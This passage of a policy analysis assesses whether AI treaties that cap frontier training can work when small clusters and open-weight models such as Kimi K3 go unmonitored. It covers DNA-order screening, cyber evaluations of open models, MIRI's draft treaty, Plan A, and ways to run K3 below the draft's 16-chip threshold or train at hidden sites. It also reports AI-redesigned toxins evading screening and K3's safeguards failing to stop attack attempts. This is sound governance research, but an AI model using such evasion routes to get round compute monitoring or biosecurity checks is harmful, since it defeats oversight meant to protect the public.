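This works the same way whether the customer designed the sequence on 100,000 chips or on a gaming card. Compliance is also unusually simple to test, because a verifier can just place an order. In an experiment made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. The result was bad for biosecurity, but it shows that a small team can check compliance across a whole industry without visiting any sites.

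Many large DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't. Tse and colleagues include mandatory screening among the measures that make a society more resilient, and argue that a more resilient society can tolerate the release of more capable models. On this view, a country that wants open-weight models has a particular reason to regulate DNA suppliers.

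AI also makes screening harder. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Suppliers will have to repeat such updates as the design tools improve. Chatbots might also advise people on how to get past the checks. OpenAI could correct the weakness SecureBio found in Astra, but couldn't have corrected it in an open model that people had already downloaded.

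Some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they don't have to order them. Manufacturers could build screening into these machines, but an owner might try to bypass it, as miners did with Nvidia's limiter. A state can also make its own DNA or take a pathogen from its own collections. Screening therefore restricts private groups but does little to verify what a government does in its own laboratories.

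Even against private groups, screening covers only one step. An attacker still needs laboratory skills, which AI may increasingly help to supply. Someone who already has a natural sample may not need synthetic DNA, though each of these routes is harder than downloading a file.

### Software attacks have no such step

Someone who attacks a computer network doesn't have to buy anything from a specialist supplier. An AI model finds a flaw, writes a program that exploits it and sends that program over the internet, all from one ordinary-looking machine. The nearest thing to a physical control is that banks and currency exchanges can sometimes block or trace payments in crimes such as ransomware, but an attacker who wants to spy or destroy data doesn't need to get paid.

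Open models can already carry out parts of such attacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated corporate network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once, which shows that it can break into a small, weakly defended network if somebody gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than most real targets because nobody was defending it. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

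In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. If that gap also held for Astra, an open model of similar ability would appear in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

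Defenders can use the time before attackers have an equally capable model to find and fix software flaws. An agreement could help by giving them early access to new closed models and by requiring companies to install fixes quickly. These duties would fall on defenders, and a government could check compliance by scanning its own networks for known flaws.

### The harms that these rules can cover

Controls on physical steps help most when a private group needs something that a supplier can refuse to sell. This is often true of biological attacks and of many chemical attacks, which need precursors. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which no model can provide. If an agreement is meant to keep terrorists from building such weapons, premise 3, that small-scale AI use can defeat the agreement's purpose, is less damaging than it first appears. A private copy of K3 might give a group better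 instructions, but the group would still have to obtain the materials. This protection is currently weak, since 36 of 38 suppliers failed a test, although governments could strengthen it without monitoring chips.

Capability tests are useful for restricting large developers and open releases. They could delay public access to a dangerous ability, provided the testers account for later fine-tuning and better tools. They can't limit what people do with models that are already available.

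Cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda can happen entirely in software. A rule against using AI for them is much like an ordinary criminal law, which investigators apply after someone has done the damage. Military use is even harder to police, because the government that would have to investigate may be the one breaking the rule. To prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks, a treaty has to delay either the training of more capable models or the public release of their weights.

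## Treaties that cap frontier training and leave small-scale AI unmonitored

Several proposed treaties would limit the training of new frontier models but let people keep using existing ones. A precedent in arms control is the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons while still allowing smaller ones.

Whether small-scale activity would defeat an AI treaty (premise 3) depends on what governments want the treaty to achieve. They may want to prevent superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every intellectual task), stop the misuse of existing models, or keep a military balance.

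### Five designs and their limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty written by MIRI, with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training runs above 10²³ FLOP on models that already exist when the agreement starts. Runs of 10²² FLOP or less need no permission, but a developer who wants to use more must show inspectors the code and data, use only approved training methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

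Governments would also have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. A large data centre could stay in place, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Anything at or below the limit could stay in place, provided nobody linked it to other chips or used it for banned training. Scher and colleagues don't propose to register every loose chip, because they expect few to remain once governments have found the clusters. They call the draft's numbers best guesses that need more study.

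Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in three other proposals: *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025). Two of the three limit hardware speed as well as the size of training runs. The table converts those speeds into numbers of H100s, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each.

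| Proposal | Training banned above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Hardware banned above | Hardware needs monitoring or a licence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for existing models) | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
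| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
| Plan A | All new training, during an initial pause | Joint regulation after the pause | No fixed limit | Nearly all AI chips, in audited data centres |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. Inkling was trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 11 times MIRI's limit and about a hundredth of Aguirre's. Only MIRI sets a separate FLOP limit for further training of existing models. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, however little compute it takes. This rule covers small jobs, but to enforce it an authority would have to learn about each job and test the result.

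The proposals also differ in how they would detect cheating. MIRI's draft and *A Narrow Path* include satellite images and power monitoring to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found no such measures in the proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

Plan A, a scenario and recommendation from the AI Futures Project, describes how American and Chinese action could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide, each country first declares its chips and the whole world pauses new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The plan recommends against publishing the weights.

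The AI Futures Project puts the share of existing chips that would escape monitoring at 1.5 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimate that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

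### Does MIRI's 16-chip limit cover a private copy of Kimi K3?

The company with 16 H200s seems to be just inside the limit, because the draft covers only clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so the company's total speed is exactly at the limit:

16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion FLOP per second

But the draft also counts the memory on the chips, and a cluster that exceeds either limit must go into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB. The company's chips have

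16 × 141 GB = 2,256 GB

The company would therefore have to declare its chips. So would anyone who kept the full version of K3 on AI chips, because the weights alone take up about 1,560 GB.

Declaring the chips wouldn't stop the company from using K3, since the draft lets people keep running existing models in monitored facilities. The company could also keep its altered copy of Inkling. The fine-tuning job with 10,000 examples used at most 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1/1,350 of the amount that requires approval.

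Someone who wanted to avoid inspectors altogether could compress K3. Unsloth measured how often its compressed versions of K3 choose the same next token as the full model.

| Version of K3 | Memory needed | Same next token as the full model | Fits within 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,600 GB | 100% | No |
| Dynamic 2-bit | 880 GB | 90% | Yes |
| Dynamic 1-bit | 610 GB | 79% | Yes |

Sixteen H100s could hold the 880 GB version with 400 GB to spare, and they wouldn't count as a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but the smallest version would still fit in the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s.

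An owner can also put most of the weights in ordinary memory, which the draft doesn't count. The Hugging Face user qtum published two compressed versions of Kimi K3 in *Kimi-K3-GGUF* and ran both on one server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory. By the draft's measure, this server has half the permitted speed and half the permitted chip memory.

Some computers don't separate the two kinds of memory. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes how Alex Ziskind ran an 817 GB version of K3 on four Apple desktop computers. Each computer's processor and graphics circuits share 512 GB of memory. Together the four are much slower than one H100, but if shared memory counts as chip memory, they have 2,048 GB and Ziskind would have to declare them. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. Two of these computers would have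 1,024 GB, which is enough for the same version and below the limit whether or not shared memory counts.

The memory rule therefore makes keeping K3 at home or in an office less convenient, but can't prevent it. Scher and colleagues included the rule to stop people from splitting a banned training run among many small clusters. The limit is well chosen for that purpose, because by their estimate 16 H100s working efficiently would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

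### Preventing superintelligence

If the goal is to prevent superintelligence, a private copy of K3 is a problem only if it helps someone build a much more capable system. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious existing models could substantially speed up that work. They also accept that a treaty would have to control inference as well as training once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research.

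Their judgement is now more than a year old. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve a small language model by training it further. Moonshot AI reports a score of 36.6 for K3, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone can download K3, so anyone with the hardware can run a model that does this work about as well as the leading closed models of mid-2026. The benchmark covers only a small part of AI research, and a private group still lacks the chips for large experiments. But a treaty signed today would leave private groups with much more capable research tools than one signed in August 2025 would have.

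MIRI's draft tries to limit this risk by restricting research itself. The restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- methods for training across many sites that inspectors don't monitor
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would classify each restricted project as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers would have to let the authorities monitor controlled projects. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Applied research in fields such as medicine and climate modelling would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

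Scher and colleagues think banning research is necessary here, though they admit it is normally a bad idea, because a cap on compute fails if researchers find ways to do more with less. They cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress.

To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of a group that size. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre did something similar by paying former weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

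Limits on AI research could slow the field a great deal without stopping every small group. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a small project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Interviews and employment records also would not reveal work that a private copy of a model did by itself.

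### How long a fixed cap holds

Suppose a dangerous ability would take *C* FLOP to train today, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of *g* each year. Developers who obey a cap of *L* FLOP can reach the ability after

*t* = ln(*C* / *L*) / ln(*g*) years

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that *g* is about 3. More recently, Moonshot AI put K3's improvement in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2 at about 2.5-fold. The two models came out roughly a year apart, which suggests that *g* is about 2.5. This figure is self-reported and covers only one company's models, but it is close to the older estimate.

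Nobody knows the true value of *C*, so the table uses an assumed value of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the highest cap. It also includes two illustrative cases, a slow one in which the treaty holds back research and a fast one in which AI speeds research up.

| Cap | *g* = 1.5 (slow research) | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 (fast research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, Aguirre) | 5.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
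| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 17 years | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 23 years | 10 years | 8.4 years | 4 years |

At the current rate of progress, each tenfold reduction in the cap keeps it effective for a little over two more years. Slowing research progress from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year more than doubles how long any cap stays effective, which explains why MIRI puts so much weight on the research ban.

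The table applies only to developers who obey the rules. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the size at which inspectors begin to miss facilities, can do roughly 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of full speed. The compute required to train the dangerous system would fall to that level after about 4.8 years if *g* is 2.5 and 4.0 years if *g* is 3, and the site could then train it in a year. The required compute would take more than four additional years to fall to MIRI's cap. Lowering the cap below about 10²⁶ FLOP therefore adds little protection against a cheating government unless inspectors also get better at finding hidden sites.

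A cluster of 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and the required compute wouldn't fall to that level for ten to twelve years. This supports leaving such clusters alone for now. But to keep covering the same abilities, the hardware limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within about three years. One to two years after that, it would have to fall to the level of a gaming card such as the RTX 5090, which has roughly a fifth of an H100's speed.

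A treaty can lower its cap over time. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Each reduction would bring more people under inspection, so approval would probably get harder to win each time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and consider it morally undesirable to try.

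### Preventing the misuse of present models

Premise 3 is true if the treaty is meant to stop people from misusing existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using published weights. None of the five designs would take K3 away from a criminal group that had downloaded it, and a single copy may be enough to do harm.

A cap still limits how much worse the problem gets. The extra training that turned Kimi K2 into Kimi K2 Thinking took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12 times what MIRI's draft allows for an existing model, so Moonshot AI could not have released an upgrade like that under the draft. OpenAI's imagined attacker, who had a million dollars to make gpt-oss more dangerous, could have done about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP with 350 H100s in a month, which is also above the limit and requires far more than 16 chips. A cap would let people who defend computer networks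 work through the weaknesses that existing models can find, instead of having to prepare for a better open model every few months.

Smaller improvements would continue, and they could accumulate. The draft sets its limits per training run and leaves open whether successive runs on the same model count toward one limit. A group with 16 H100s could finish a run just below 10²² FLOP in a week, publish the result and let another group continue from there. After ten such runs, the model would have received almost 10²³ FLOP of further training without anyone asking for approval. People could also combine many adapters that each teach a different skill. A treaty could count all the training that went into a model and its predecessors, but fine-tuners don't always disclose which model they started from or how much compute they used.

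Plan A would keep the weights of future frontier models closed. The unofficial summary quotes two reasons. A covert project could use published weights to start an intelligence explosion, and people can easily remove the safeguards from an open model, which might then help terrorists design a biological weapon. Closed weights would also reduce the supply of new models to private users. They wouldn't affect models already in circulation, such as K3, so the treaty would still need controls on DNA orders and faster software repairs to protect against those models.

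### Keeping a military balance

A treaty can also aim to stop either side from getting too far ahead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this by limiting the total size of each navy and naming the ships each country had to scrap. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union could each deploy up to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A few hidden weapons would have violated START but hardly changed the balance between the two countries.

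Private copies of open models matter even less in this case, because both sides can download them. A government that secretly ran AI on an extra 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would have more capacity for planning or hacking, but not enough to change the balance of power if its rival used the same models.

Secret training is a bigger threat, because a much better model could be worth more than many extra copies of an old one. At 40 per cent of full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but one with 100,000 would need less than ten months. Hiding a site that large would be difficult but perhaps possible. If one government controlled all of the roughly 300,000 chips that would escape Plan A and could make them work together, it could complete such a run in about three months. Inspectors protecting a military balance should therefore focus on finding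 large sites.

Armed forces will probably object to foreign inspectors in their data centres. MIRI's draft treaty allows automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also give governments an obvious place to cheat.

Plan A adds a deterrent called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them, so neither could use the collapse to race ahead. The deterrent depends on leaders being willing to destroy some of their most valuable property during a crisis.

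### The case for leaving small clusters alone

One advantage of a high limit is that it exempts most people from monitoring. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals owned that many. A government could honestly tell hobbyists, universities and most companies that no inspector would visit them, and it would need fewer inspectors. A lower limit would also be much harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

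Countries may also be more willing to sign a treaty that lets them keep using AI. MIRI's draft lets members buy chips and run existing models under monitoring, and has them refuse chip sales to non-members by default. A ban on all AI chips would be easier to verify, but every member would lose AI's benefits.

Plan A's supporters also argue that hidden projects are less dangerous when open research continues. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the public ones. If everyone else stopped completely, the same project would get closer to superintelligence every year. The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop Plan S and thinks even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within about a decade. It acknowledges that the choice is uncertain, and that Plan S is better if the deal would be stable and more capable AI would do little to help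 safety research.

Supporters of a full stop can fairly object that the public projects keep moving towards superintelligence under Plan A. The plan is therefore safer than Plan S only if researchers learn to control these AI systems before they become too powerful.

### Critics of Plan A and the replies

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on giant data centres would not be enough, because if researchers remain free to share ideas, somebody may publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, where inspectors would not be looking. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication of AI research, as they have long done with military radar, and to let only people with a security clearance see the most advanced work, which is almost the opposite of what Total Research Transparency does.

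One person replied that the criticism was overstated because Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One of Plan A's authors added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to stricter rules if there was enough political support and a way to limit that harm.

Another participant asked how secrecy would work between rivals. Under the reader's proposal, American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn about any very efficient method and could then run it in secret. The reader agreed that this would be very bad and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay. The author's side has the better argument here, because neither government could verify that the other wasn't using such a method. But openness would give the method to everybody, including groups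 that no treaty binds.

Whether such a treaty would work depends largely on whether new methods require large experiments. A defender of the plan estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If so, a limit on compute also slows the research that would undermine it, and the slow column in the table above may be realistic. If small laboratories can make the important discoveries, a treaty that doesn't monitor them could fail with little warning. Neither side offered evidence that would settle the question.

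Some critics worry about the computing capacity that Plan A would build. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, acknowledges that more data centres make any failure of verification more harmful, and that research would speed up if the deal broke down while the chips survived. According to the unofficial summary, Larsen thinks building the data centres makes sense only if fast progress has large benefits, monitoring is reliable and the two countries would really destroy the chips. A contributor to the project prefers a variant that restricts the supply of chips and puts less effort into slowing algorithmic progress, and thinks it could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

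*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more basic objection that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but has no procedure for deciding what to do with that information. If auditors found a worrying result in an American model and the US government considered it harmless, even perfect monitoring wouldn't settle the dispute. MIRI's draft has a clearer rule, since a large training run needs approval from both countries' inspectors. However, this lets each country block the other's research for reasons unrelated to safety.

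Neither plan has a settled answer for consumer hardware. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten notes that Plan A foresees possible restrictions if consumer demand for compute grows rapidly, and argues that economic data would reveal such growth in time. That is plausible for sales of new chips, but better algorithms could make the gaming cards people already own more dangerous without any new sales appearing in the data.

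### What governments have agreed by December 2026

No government has accepted a cap on training. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The meeting also produced an understanding on military AI, but it appeared in none of the written statements that followed, according to Voice of America.

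Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

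The reported terms of these agreements include no compute threshold, chip register or right to inspect data centres. Their closest provision to verification is outside testing, and the Paris Call lets its signatories decide when that is appropriate. An incident channel could still be useful, because two governments that exchange warnings learn whom to call and how much to trust the reply. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.
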